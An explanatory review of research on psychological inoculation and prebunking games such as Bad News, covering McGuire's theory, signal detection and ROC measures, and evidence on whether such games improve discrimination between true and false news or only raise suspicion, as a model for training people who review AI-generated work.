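# Prebunking and inoculation games as a model for training people to spot AI errors

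## What is psychological inoculation, and how is error-spotting measured?

Psychological inoculation is a method of making people harder to mislead. Before people encounter misleading material, they receive a warning that it is coming and then see weakened examples of it, each with an explanation or a refutation. Social psychologists devised the method around 1960 to protect beliefs against persuasion. In the past decade, researchers have applied it to online misinformation, often through short browser games.

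A newer question is whether the same kind of training could help reviewers, the people who check AI-made work before anyone uses it. Reviewers often lack expertise in the subject they are checking. Someone without legal training may have to decide whether an AI summary of a lease is right, and wrong summaries read as smoothly as right ones. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested AI assistants on news questions and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, according to the summary Stafford quotes in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and probably have lower error rates, so reviewers have to find fewer errors among more correct work.

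Reviewers can accept AI output that is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or reject output that is right, which is called under-reliance. Training might reduce both if AI output goes wrong in recurring ways, such as invented references or omitted conditions. A course could teach a list of these AI failure types, but a reviewer who takes a one-hour course in January may have forgotten most of the list by June, when they still have work to check. Inoculation researchers have spent longer working on the same two problems, what to teach and how to make it last.

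### McGuire's theory

William J. McGuire, then at the University of Illinois, was interested in beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, which he called cultural truisms. His examples came from health, such as the beliefs that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal and see a doctor once a year. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, McGuire (1961) assumed that people mostly defend such beliefs by avoiding arguments against them, which creates an "aseptic" environment. A person who has never heard a case against yearly check-ups is very sure of them but has no practice defending them, so the belief is vulnerable to a strong counterargument.

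McGuire expected that giving people more reasons for what they already believe would help little, because someone who thinks a belief is beyond question will regard further support as labouring the obvious and won't take much of it in. He proposed an alternative based on vaccination. A person raised in a germ-free environment builds up defences after exposure to a weakened virus, so he reasoned that a person with an overprotected belief might build up defences after exposure to weakened counterarguments. In another 1961 paper, McGuire specified that the counterarguments should be strong enough to stimulate the person's defences but not strong enough to overcome them.

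The inoculation was an essay of about 600 words. Its opening paragraph said that the belief was obviously true but that one occasionally hears misguided attacks on it, and named two. Two further paragraphs refuted those attacks in detail, and the attacks counted as weak because they were presented with their refutations. One version, on yearly medical check-ups, refuted the objections that they would overwhelm medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors.

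This should produce resistance partly because the refutation makes a particular counterargument less plausible, so the same argument is less persuasive when people later meet it in a stronger form. McGuire also expected some protection against arguments that the essay never mentioned, because people would be motivated to build their own defences. Reading even a weak attack shows them that their belief is open to attack, a recognition that inoculation researchers call "threat". Threat should push people to look for their own reasons to hold the belief, which they can use against any attack. McGuire thought this search would take a while because people have little practice defending truisms. He therefore hypothesised that protection against new arguments would grow at first, then shrink as the motivation wore off.

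Threat remains the least settled part of the theory. Henderson and Pallett point out in *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* that McGuire never measured it. Later researchers often measured it as something close to fear, whereas McGuire meant an awareness of being vulnerable. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) distinguish implicit threat, which comes from encountering unexpected counterarguments, from explicit threat, which comes from a forewarning.

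Forewarning is the part of inoculation that tells people they are about to be misled, without teaching them how. It is easy to add, since an AI company can put "this system can make mistakes" under every answer. In inoculation theory, though, a warning is not enough. The threat it creates gives people a reason to defend themselves, but they also need the means to do so. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes threat as necessary for resistance but not sufficient.

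McGuire was cautious about how widely his ideas applied. He suspected that they might fail for openly controversial beliefs, which people already know others attack, and he had considered only one kind of attack, an authoritative-sounding message that people had to read. Reviewing AI work fits neither condition well. A reviewer has no cherished belief about the lease to protect. The closest thing to a truism here is probably the habit of trusting fluent, well-formatted answers, which may never have been seriously challenged. A reviewer who already distrusts the system has less of this trust to lose, and a warning may add little except more distrust.

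### From single claims to general techniques

Misinformation researchers now use "prebunking" to mean any effort to counter misleading content before people encounter it, whereas debunking corrects a falsehood afterwards. Inoculation is the best-studied form of prebunking. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, divides inoculation treatments by what they teach and by how much the learner has to do.

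McGuire's essays were issue-based, meaning they prepared people for particular arguments on one subject. In misinformation research, issue-based inoculation guards against particular false claims. For example, in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) gave readers a text that prepares them for the claim that climate scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. A reader who has absorbed the text is better prepared to judge a petition that makes this claim, but not a false story about vaccines.

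Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognize a general method of misleading, such as emotional manipulation, that can appear on any subject. Maertens and colleagues also studied a short video of this kind, on how emotional language is used to mislead. The approach is attractive because it can apply to many different claims. Producers of misinformation can invent new claims faster than anyone can refute them, but they may use a fairly small number of methods.

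The technique-based version is the natural model for reviewers. Nobody can list in advance the false sentences an AI system will write, but listing the types of failure seems at least possible. An invented reference, for example, is the same kind of fault in a medical leaflet as in a legal memo. The drawback is that someone who learns a technique learns a cue that also appears in sound material, and so may wrongly reject that material. Honest reporters sometimes write with emotion, and real references sometimes look odd. Someone who has only learned that a specific claim is false can reject that claim and leave everything else alone. As Stafford notes, opinions differ on whether misinformation has reliable surface signs at all.

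Inoculation is also divided into passive and active kinds. In passive inoculation, people read or watch a refutation that someone else has prepared, such as the climate text. In active inoculation, they produce some of the material themselves. McGuire had participants write their own refutations in some of his experiments. The usual modern form is a game, such as *Bad News*, whose players create and spread toned-down misinformation in a simulated social network. The two divisions are independent, so an inoculation can be both technique-based and passive, like the video on emotional language.

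Whatever the format, the effect of inoculation may shrink over time. Researchers call this decay, a term Maertens and colleagues use regardless of the cause. On McGuire's account, people may lose the motivation to defend themselves, while other researchers think that people mainly forget what they learned. A booster, which is a later session meant to restore or prolong the effect of the first, should renew the sense of threat if people have lost motivation, or go over the content again if they have forgotten it.

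### Measuring whether people spot errors

McGuire scored his treatments by how strongly people still held a belief after an attack on it, on a scale from 1 to 15. He wrote every attack himself as propaganda for people to resist, so in his experiments more resistance was always better. But much of the AI output a reviewer sees is sound, and rejecting it is a mistake.

Any fair test therefore has to include both faulty and sound items, and count both hits (faulty items flagged) and false alarms (sound items flagged). The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items a person flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items they flag. A low H is a sign of over-reliance, and a high F is a sign of under-reliance.

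Signal detection theory is the standard way to interpret the two rates together. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that it applies wherever people must tell two kinds of thing apart, as in medical diagnosis and factory inspection. In reviewing, each item gives the reviewer a strong or faint impression of wrongness. Faulty items give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap because some faulty items look fine and some sound ones look suspicious. The reviewer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and flags everything above it. Lowering the threshold catches more faulty items but also flags more sound ones. To catch more faults while raising fewer false alarms, the reviewer must get better at telling the groups apart, which reduces the overlap.

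So there are two quantities to estimate. Discrimination is the ability to tell faulty items from sound ones, measured apart from any general tendency to flag. Response bias is a general readiness or reluctance to flag items, whatever their quality. The formulas are:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here d' (read "d-prime") measures discrimination and c measures response bias. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. Sixty per cent lies below the point 0.253 standard deviations above the middle, so z(60%) is 0.253. Proportions under one half give negative values, so z(20%) is −0.842. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell the groups apart, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c means the person is reluctant to flag, and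 a negative c means they flag readily.

Suppose an untrained reviewer flags 60% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones. Then d' is 0.253 + 0.842, or about 1.10. Two courses, A and B, each raise the hit rate to 80%.

| Reviewer | Hit rate (H) | False-alarm rate (F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |
| After training A | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After training B | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0.00 |

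Training A made the reviewer more suspicious of every item but did not change d', so the reviewer became no better at telling faulty items from sound ones. Only training B improved judgement, yet a test made up only of faulty items would score the two courses as equally good. Researchers disagree about which of these two effects inoculation games have.

After training B, c changes even though the false-alarm rate has not moved and the reviewer treats sound items exactly as before. This happens because c measures the distance from the reviewer's threshold to the midpoint between the sound and faulty items, and that midpoint moves when faulty items start to look more wrong. Since the change in c can look like a greater readiness to flag, it is safer to read c alongside the raw hit and false-alarm rates than alone.

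How much training A would matter at work depends on how common faults are. If 10 of 100 pieces of AI work are faulty, the untrained reviewer catches 6 faults and wrongly flags 18 sound pieces. After training A, the reviewer catches 8 and wrongly flags 36. After training B, the reviewer catches 8 and wrongly flags 18. Training A therefore adds two catches and 18 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than nine times as bad as raising a false alarm. It can be, for example when the fault is a wrong drug dose. Even then, an employer could probably get the same result without any training by telling the reviewer to flag anything doubtful. Stanislaw and Todorov describe radiologists who are instructed to do something similar. They go through all the images with a low threshold, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high threshold.

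The formula for d' separates discrimination from bias only if impressions of wrongness follow a normal curve for both faulty and sound items, with the same spread. Otherwise, a pure change in suspicion can show up as a change in d'. Researchers cannot check these assumptions from flag-or-pass answers, so they need graded ones, such as a rating from 1 to 6 of how likely an item is to be faulty. Each step on the scale can serve as a threshold with its own hit and false-alarm rates, and plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures discrimination, typically from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. It equals the chance that the person would pick out the faulty item when shown one faulty and one sound item. If the assumptions behind d' hold, that chance is about 78% for the untrained reviewer,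 78% after training A and 88% after training B.

Misinformation studies differ in what they count as a hit. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* defines a hit as judging a true item to be true. Defining it instead as judging a false item to be false leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so the same value of c can indicate opposite biases in different papers.

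Most inoculation studies also report an effect size, written d, which is easy to confuse with d'. Effect size is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of scores; by convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. It compares groups of people, usually trained and untrained, on whatever score the researchers chose, whereas d' measures how well a single reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones. If the score is the share of faulty items that people flag, training A could produce a large d without changing d'.

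## How does an inoculation game teach manipulation techniques?

*Bad News*, the best-known inoculation game, runs in a web browser and takes about 15 minutes. DROG, a Dutch organisation that works against disinformation, wrote it with the University of Cambridge researchers Roozenbeek and van der Linden. They released a Dutch version in November 2017 and an English one in early 2018. The player tries to become a successful producer of fake news. *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) describes how the player starts as an anonymous social media user and ends up running a fictional fake news empire.

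The player sees a short text, a headline or a simulated tweet and picks one of a few responses. Two meters show followers and credibility. Both rise when the player does what a real producer of disinformation would do. One or the other falls when the player lies too blatantly, posts something ridiculous or behaves like a responsible journalist. The player therefore has to find misleading posts that are still believable. The final score is the number of followers. According to Roozenbeek and van der Linden, a player whose credibility drops to zero loses. But Henderson and Pallett, who tried the browser games in late 2024, report that nobody can lose *Bad News* or similar games, where a bad choice mostly leads to a scolding and another try.

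### Six levels, six techniques

Each level teaches one technique and ends with a badge. DROG's *Information Sheet* (2018), a guide for teachers, goes through them in order.

The game opens by letting the player impersonate Donald Trump declaring war on North Korea, the US Geological Survey warning of a huge earthquake near London, or the children's channel Nickelodeon cancelling *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Two simulated Twitter users fall for the hoax. The player then sets up a news site by picking a name and a slogan, which shows how little effort it takes to look professional.

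In the emotion level, the player chooses a subject, climate change or genetically modified organisms, and one of three ways to cover it: attack the scientists, post an emotional story or talk about the science. Talking about the science is received badly. The player uses one of the other two approaches to make a meme or an article, and the game counts angry replies from followers as success.

Polarisation means driving the political left and right further apart, often by exaggerating a true story. The player might blame a local chemical spill on either big corporations or the government. The first tweets about it attract little attention, so the player makes the story look bigger and buys 4,000 bots (automated accounts) to spread it. If the player prefers real news to invented news, the game praises the choice because real stories can be exaggerated. The Daily Dot quotes the reply: "It's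 often better to blow an existing story way out of proportion."

The conspiracy level first offers the player only absurd theories. One is that schools have stopped teaching cursive handwriting so that people will stop reading the *Communist Manifesto*. Followers object, and the player has to find something more believable, such as a sinister purpose behind a UN treaty or a vaccination programme. The player earns points for raising doubts about the official account and loses them for wild assertions.

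A fact-checker then debunks the player's theory, which leads into the level on discrediting opponents. The player loses points for apologising and recovers by denying everything or attacking the fact-checker. The last level, on trolling, combines the earlier techniques to bait people into an emotional reaction. After a plane crash, the player hints at a cover-up, impersonates a victim's relative or doctors a photograph, and can use the bots to spread a hashtag. The game ends when the chairman of the fictional crash investigation resigns.

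Some of these six techniques are harder to spot than others. Emotional wording is visible in a single headline, but a reader who sees only the headline may not be able to detect bots or impersonation, because those depend on who is posting.

### Where the warning and the refutation are

McGuire weakened his attacks by refuting them, but the dose in *Bad News* is weak mainly because players have just made the posts themselves and so know they are misleading, and because many of the posts are silly. *Improving Vaccine Attitudes through Interactive Games* gives a similar account of a later game, *Cranky Uncle Vaccine*, in which the designers weaken the misinformation by exposing the misleading technique behind it.

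*Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes the inoculation in *Bad News* as a combination of warnings about fake news and exposure to weakened techniques. Henderson and Pallett could not tell from the published descriptions whether the forewarning is meant to come at the start or during play. They think much of the threat is probably implicit, since watching a simulated audience fall for a hoax may help players recognise that they could fall for one too. This is plausible, but researchers have measured threat for only four of the 22 games in the review.

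*Bad News* has even less of the detailed refutation that McGuire used. The closest equivalent is the fact-checker, whom the player must discredit to win. Players learn how a method works and which version of it an audience will believe. The designers assume that someone who has used a trick will recognise it later.

### Other games and the videos

Henderson and Pallett count ten later games with the same basic design as *Bad News*. *Go Viral!* applies it to misinformation about vaccines. In *Harmony Square*, the player is a secret operative causing havoc in a peaceful community during an election campaign. *Cranky Uncle*, which is about climate misinformation, departs further from the design. It alternates quizzes with story and explanation, and it teaches the logical fallacies found in misleading arguments. Its players spend much of their time answering questions about misinformation, rather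 than producing it for most of the 15 minutes as they would in *Bad News*. Joi (2026), in *The games 'inoculating' us against health misinformation*, lists cherry-picked data and fake experts among the tricks in the vaccine edition of *Cranky Uncle*.

The short videos give viewers no choices to make. Each one teaches a single technique, such as using emotional language to mislead. Stephan Lewandowsky, who worked with Maertens and colleagues on their comparison of formats, said in a statement carried by Neuroscience News that the effects were "nearly the same" for videos, games and text. An earlier comparison of *Go Viral!* with infographics gave a similar result at first, but after a week only the game still had a detectable effect. *Politricks*, a preprint on active and passive tools, points out that there are still few direct comparisons. But if watching or reading works about as well as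 playing, the meters and role-play probably don't account for much of the immediate benefit.

### Does it help to play the manipulator?

Casting players as the villain is reasonable because it makes them think about how someone could be misled, and it may make them uneasy enough to want to defend themselves. But fighting misinformation is closer to what they would do in real life, so that role may be better practice.

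In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation*, Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) built and tested two versions of a game called *Bad Vaxx*. Both versions have the same teaching content, which covers four manipulation techniques through four characters, including a fake expert called Dr. Forge. In the "evil" version, the player is the characters' apprentice and helps them spread vaccine misinformation. In the "good" version, the player tries to defeat them. Across three randomised trials with 2,326 Americans, participants played one of the two versions or were in a control group that played neither. All of them rated how manipulative a set of social media posts was.

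Appel and colleagues scored discernment, which in this literature usually means the gap between a person's average ratings of misleading and sound items. Pooled over the three trials, the good version improved discernment by d = 0.31 compared with no game, and the evil version by d = 0.16. For decisions about what to share, the figures were 0.34 and 0.11. The good version's advantage in rating posts was not statistically significant in any single trial. It may also have arisen because the evil version was less clear, since the researchers wrote the good version first and then mirrored it. Still, these are large randomised trials, and they provide no evidence that players need to be the villain.

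*Join This Group*, a game made for players in northern India, borrowed the mechanics of *Bad News* but cast the player as a defender. Henderson and Pallett describe it as unsuccessful. It also had a different audience and subject from *Bad News*, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of the player's role.

This helps anyone who wants to adapt the method for people who check AI work. An AI system can invent a reference without trying to deceive anyone, so a game about such errors may have no natural villain for the player to act as.

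### Is it enough to know the techniques?

In the third *Bad Vaxx* trial, Appel and colleagues also tested what players had learned, using 16 headlines that varied in whether they were true, whether they were manipulative and which technique they used, if any. Players of either version identified the technique correctly 53% of the time, compared with 47% for control participants (d = 0.37). Players were not significantly better overall at judging whether headlines were true. This part of the study was exploratory, but the results fit the game's design, which teaches manipulation techniques and not facts about vaccines. A trained player could still believe a false headline that uses none of the four techniques.

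People might instead learn to spot false headlines by seeing many examples, without a list of tricks. Psychologists call this inductive learning. People can learn to tell bird species or painters apart by guessing at examples and hearing whether each guess was right, often without being able to say what they noticed. Seeing both categories usually helps, because the contrast shows which features matter. *Bad News* offers little of this contrast, since players mostly handle fake news and get little practice at recognising real news.

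Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) tested the idea in *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*. They randomly assigned 282 people in the United States to one of four groups. One group judged 42 real headlines, half true and half false, and learned after each one whether they were right. A second group did the same exercise with added game elements: brighter colours, a progress bar, badges and some chat with a narrator. The third group played *Bad News* and the fourth had no training. Everyone then rated 36 new headlines, again half true and half false, on a scale from "certainly false" to "certainly true".

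None of the training made a difference. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.79 with no training, 0.79 after plain practice, 0.81 after gamified practice and 0.79 after *Bad News*. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 38 times more likely if the four groups performed equally well than if they differed. The game elements did not make the exercise more appealing either. In the plain practice group, 69% said they would do their training again, compared with 56% for *Bad News* and 43% for gamified practice.

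This weakens the idea that practice with feedback is enough, but does not refute it. The training was short and showed each example only once, whereas successful studies of inductive learning often use more examples and repeat them. The practice headlines also came with their sources and the test headlines did not, so participants who had sensibly learned to rely on the source could not use it in the test. The false headlines in the test were ordinary ones that the researchers had not chosen to illustrate the six techniques in *Bad News*, which a defender of the game could call unfair. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues reply that they wanted to know what works on the headlines people actually see, which seems the right standard for a reviewer too.

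Some game elements may help players learn. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reports an experiment with 196 people in which the control group played a different game. Those who played *Bad News* became better at spotting misinformation techniques than the control group, so the benefit did not come from simply playing a game. However, all 18 test headlines were fake, so the players could just have become more suspicious of headlines in general.

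### Adding feedback to the game

*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments in which people played an inoculation game. In some conditions, they then practised on examples and got feedback on how they had done.

In the first experiment, 191 people rated 12 Twitter posts for reliability, played *Bad News* and rated 12 new posts. Half, chosen at random, also had to name the technique used in each new post, and were then told whether their rating was correct, whether the post was real or fake, and which technique it used. A week later, everyone rated the original 12 posts again. Players without feedback rated misinformation slightly lower than before (by 0.14 standard deviations), and their ratings of real news had not changed. Compared with the other players, the feedback group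 lowered its ratings of misinformation by 0.56 standard deviations more and raised its ratings of real news by 1.03.

Those differences are large for a few minutes of extra work, but the feedback may have inflated them. Participants got positive feedback only for ratings near the ends of the scale, so they may have learned to give more extreme answers. If someone who used to rate fake posts 3 and real ones 5 now rates them 1 and 7, the gap has tripled, but the person is no better at telling fake posts from real ones.

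Leder and colleagues therefore split up the feedback in a second experiment, in which 312 people in the UK played *Bad News* and then rated posts. One group learned only whether each rating was right or wrong. Another also saw the "ideal" rating, which was always at the very end of the scale. A third had to name the technique and could reread the explanation of it. The control group rated the same posts without feedback. After a week, simple right-or-wrong feedback had lowered ratings of misinformation by 0.35 standard deviations relative to the control group and raised ratings of real news by 0.47. The figures for the group shown ideal ratings were 0.71 and 0.74, which suggests that some of the effect in the first experiment came from teaching people to use the ends of the scale. Because the control group had practised on the same posts, practice alone does not explain the benefit of feedback.

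Surprisingly, the group that named techniques did not rate misinformation reliably lower than the control group did, although their trust in real news rose by 0.41 standard deviations. Leder and colleagues suggest that looking for the right label may have distracted them from judging whether the post was reliable. The result suggests that a course should not spend all its practice time on naming types of error, because the decision that matters for a reviewer is whether to accept the work. It does not show that teaching techniques is useless, since everyone had already met the techniques in the game.

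The other four experiments used the public versions of the games. In *Harmony Square*, the researchers added five headlines, three of them misleading, just before the final test. Players judged each one and received an explanation. Anyone who flagged a real headline was warned about being too sceptical. *Bad News* had a similar exercise with four headlines, in which players also chose a technique. The table shows how average reliability ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed between the start and the end of play.

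| Game | Feedback exercise | Misinformation | Real news | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* (559 players) | No | −0.38 | −0.36 | +0.02 |
| *Harmony Square* | Yes | −0.19 | +0.77 | +0.96 |
| *Bad News* (1,890 players) | No | −0.37 | −0.27 | +0.10 |
| *Bad News* | Yes | −0.26 | +0.20 | +0.46 |

*Harmony Square* players who got no feedback marked down real news almost as much as misinformation. Players who got feedback were less harsh on misinformation than the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from greater trust in real news. Feedback seems to have helped mostly by stopping people from rejecting sound items, though some of this benefit may be a short-lived effect of having just heard a warning against excessive scepticism.

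These comparisons are weaker than the laboratory ones because the researchers did not assign players at random. They switched the exercise on for some weeks and off for others, so different people may have played each version. The size of the benefit also depends heavily on the measure. The area under the ROC curve is less affected by how emphatically people use the scale. On that measure, the benefit of feedback was d = 0.39 in *Harmony Square* but only 0.06 in the *Bad News* experiment shown in the table.

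### Which ingredient does the evidence favour?

Practice with feedback on a mix of faulty and sound examples has the best support of anything researchers have varied, at least when it follows a lesson on the techniques. That support is moderate at most, because it comes from two randomised experiments with about 500 people in total, run by a team that included designers of the games. The samples of real news were also small, with only three real posts in each set of 12.

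It is also unclear whether the game contributes anything. Leder and colleagues did not test feedback without a game, and Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues, who did, found no benefit. Perhaps people need to learn what to look for before feedback can help them, which would explain both results. But the two teams also used different headlines, amounts of practice and tests, and any of these could be the reason. Building questions into a game doesn't guarantee success either. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians*, a randomised trial of an Arabic edition of *Cranky Uncle Vaccine*, found no clinically significant difference between the game and a control video about climate change.

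An experiment could settle much of this by assigning people to a lesson on techniques, practice with feedback, both, or neither, then testing everyone on the same unfamiliar items. Leder and colleagues doubt that many people would volunteer for a feedback exercise with no story or humour, and have since added feedback to *Bad News*, *Harmony Square* and *Go Viral!*. Willingness to volunteer matters less for reviewers, whose employers can make the exercise part of the job.

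## Do players get better at telling true from false, or only more suspicious?

Supporters and critics of *Bad News* agree that people who have just played the game rate fake posts as less reliable than they did before. They disagree about how it affects players' trust in true posts, and therefore about whether players learn to judge better or only become more suspicious.

One of the best-known early results comes from a 2020 experiment by Basol and colleagues. Participants rated the reliability of 18 fake Twitter posts, three for each technique in *Bad News*, from 1 ("not at all reliable") to 7 ("very reliable"). They then played either *Bad News* or, in the control group, Tetris, and rated the same posts again. Ratings fell further among people who played *Bad News*, by d = 0.60 according to *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023).

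Such a drop could come from greater suspicion of all posts, as with training A in the earlier example. Basol and colleagues also asked their participants to rate three true posts, but they do not mention those ratings in their paper.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not show whether players get better at telling true from false or only more suspicious. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies with 85,373 participants, measures how credible people find misleading content and how likely they say they are to share it. A treatment that made people distrust everything would lower both.

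Inoculation could realistically make players more suspicious of true information as well as false, because it includes a warning. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media reduced belief in both true and false headlines. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham add that rejecting the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. Someone who doubts the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may go unvaccinated, whereas the belief that 5G towers cause the disease mainly puts the towers at risk of damage.

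### How ROC curves separate the two effects

A ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for flagging posts, using each step on the rating scale as a possible cut-off.

The table shows invented figures for a player who learns nothing from a game except to rate every post one point lower than before.

| Flag posts rated at or below | Fake posts flagged, before | True posts flagged, before | Fake posts flagged, after | True posts flagged, after |
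|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | 31% | 5% | 50% | 14% |
| 3 | 50% | 14% | 69% | 27% |
| 4 | 69% | 27% | 84% | 46% |
| 5 | 84% | 46% | 93% | 66% |
| 6 | 93% | 66% | 100% | 100% |

Apart from the last row, the "after" pairs are the "before" pairs moved up one row, so the points lie on the same curve and the player has only moved along it. A player who got better at telling fake posts from true ones would flag more fake posts while flagging the same share of true ones. The curve would then bow further towards the corner that represents perfect performance, and the area under it would grow.

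Subtracting the rate for true posts from the rate for fake ones can make a more suspicious player look like a better judge. At a cut-off of 3, the player flags 19 percentage points more of the fake posts and 13 points more of the true ones, so the gap grows from 36 points to 42 even though discrimination has not changed. A small drop in trust in true posts alongside a larger drop for fake posts therefore does not prove that a game works.

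Psychologists have made this mistake before in research on police line-ups. Many believed that witnesses do better when they see the people in a line-up one at a time, because this reduced mistaken identifications more than correct ones. As Modirrousta-Galian and Higham recount, a later ROC analysis favoured showing everyone at once. Witnesses who saw one person at a time may have been more reluctant to pick anyone.

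### What the early studies look like with true posts included

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham looked for studies of misinformation games that collected ratings of both true and fake news and whose data they could obtain. Five of 41 candidate papers qualified, four on *Bad News* and one on *Go Viral!*. Researchers involved in developing the games wrote all five.

For each participant, they calculated the area under the ROC curve and an index of response bias. The index runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean the participant was more ready to judge posts false. Four of the experiments had randomly assigned people to an inoculation game or Tetris: one published by Basol and colleagues in 2020, two by Maertens and colleagues in 2021, and a test of *Go Viral!* by Basol and colleagues in 2021. The table shows how much the group averages changed between the test before play and the tests afterwards.

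| Experiment | Area under the curve: game | Area under the curve: Tetris | Bias index: game | Bias index: Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, Basol 2020 (198 people) | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| *Bad News*, Maertens 2021, first experiment (118) | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| *Bad News*, Maertens 2021, second experiment (110) | +0.03 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| *Go Viral!*, Basol 2021 (386) | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.16 | +0.03 |

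In every experiment, people who played the inoculation game became more ready to call posts false, and they changed much more than the Tetris players did. Discrimination hardly changed in either group. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham pooled these results with those from experiments that had no Tetris control group. Suspicion rose by d = 0.57 in the inoculation groups and by 0.16 in the control groups, a statistically significant difference. Discrimination rose by 0.17 and 0.09, a difference that was not significant.

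They concluded that the games do not improve discrimination, but these figures are too weak to support that claim. The inoculated group did slightly better than the Tetris group in all four experiments, by 0.01 to 0.03. With a difference of that size, a person shown one fake and one true post would pick out the fake one to three more times in a hundred. This could easily be noise, but it could also be a real and very small benefit. The pooled comparison is too imprecise to tell which, since its standard error gives a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to 0.4 for the games' effect on discrimination. Most of the *Bad News* tests contained only two or three true posts, so a single odd post could change a participant's score a lot.

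There is better evidence that players become more suspicious than that they become more accurate, but the cause of the suspicion is unclear. Players may demand more evidence before they believe a post, or every post may look less credible to them. The difference could matter for undoing the effect. Telling players to be less strict might be enough if they have raised their standards, but probably not if everything now looks doubtful to them.

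The reanalysis did find a clear improvement in one sample, the 13,564 online players whom Roozenbeek and van der Linden studied in 2019. Their average area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91 (d = 0.17). But the true items were that President Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that the United Kingdom would leave the European Union. Almost everyone had heard both from the mainstream media, and participants gave them an average of 6.1 out of 7 before the game. The researchers had made up the fake items, such as a report that a salary dispute would delay the eighth season of *Game of Thrones*. Someone who had become suspicious of everything would mark down the *Game of Thrones* story more than the news about the wall.

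By contrast, Basol and colleagues used less obvious true posts in 2020, including one saying that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. Participants gave these posts the highest reliability rating only about 10% of the time, compared with 60% in the 2019 study, and the improvement in discrimination disappeared. In another online study, by Roozenbeek and colleagues, *Bad News* made players more suspicious of a harder-to-judge set of headlines but did not noticeably change suspicion or discrimination for an easier set.

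These comparisons are good evidence that the choice of true items can hide or reveal a rise in suspicion, but they don't show that players would have learned nothing if the tests had been longer.

### New experiments with more true posts

Graham and colleagues report the results of four versions of the 2020 experiment, run by teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada. In total, 353 students rated 24 fake and 8 true posts before and after playing *Bad News* or Tetris. The teams updated the posts, adapted them for Canadians, and asked how true or accurate each post was instead of how reliable.

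All four teams reproduced the original finding. Compared with Tetris, *Bad News* lowered ratings of fake posts by between 0.56 and 1.23 standard deviations, about as much as in 2020 or more. But it also lowered ratings of true posts. Across the teams, players' belief fell by d = 0.58 for fake posts and d = 0.51 for true ones. Three teams found about equal drops. The fourth found a drop of 0.64 for fake posts and 0.36 for true ones, a difference that was just statistically significant, but the difference was not significant when Graham and colleagues combined all the data.

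The game also had no detectable effect on the area under the curve in their ROC analysis. The data were about eight times more likely if the *Bad News* and Tetris groups told true from false equally well than if they did not. Suspicion increased much more in the *Bad News* group than in the Tetris group.

This is the most direct evidence against the game because the researchers were independent of its designers, had a randomised control group and used more true posts than the original study. But the participants were undergraduates at one university, and eight true posts is still not many. Three quarters of the posts were fake, so it was reasonable to be suspicious. The researchers chose this mix because they thought a more even one might weaken the game's effect. The Tetris players saw the same mix, so it can't by itself explain the difference between the groups, but *Bad News* may have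 made its players more likely to notice how many posts were fake.

Stafford also cites *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) as an independent demonstration that people become more sceptical without getting better at telling true from false. Hoes and colleagues tested measures such as fact-checks and media-literacy tips, not inoculation games. Their result adds to the general worry that warning people about falsehoods makes them doubt true claims, but it is only indirect evidence about *Bad News*.

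### The exception from India

One study of *Bad News*, by Iyengar and colleagues (2023), seemed to avoid these objections. It recruited 1,002 adults through Indian universities and asked them to rate Indian headlines before and after the game. The true headlines were hard enough to recognize that their ratings had room to rise, and ROC analysis showed that discrimination improved by d = 0.45, far more than in any Western sample. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards. If the second set was easier, people would have seemed to improve even if the game had taught them nothing.

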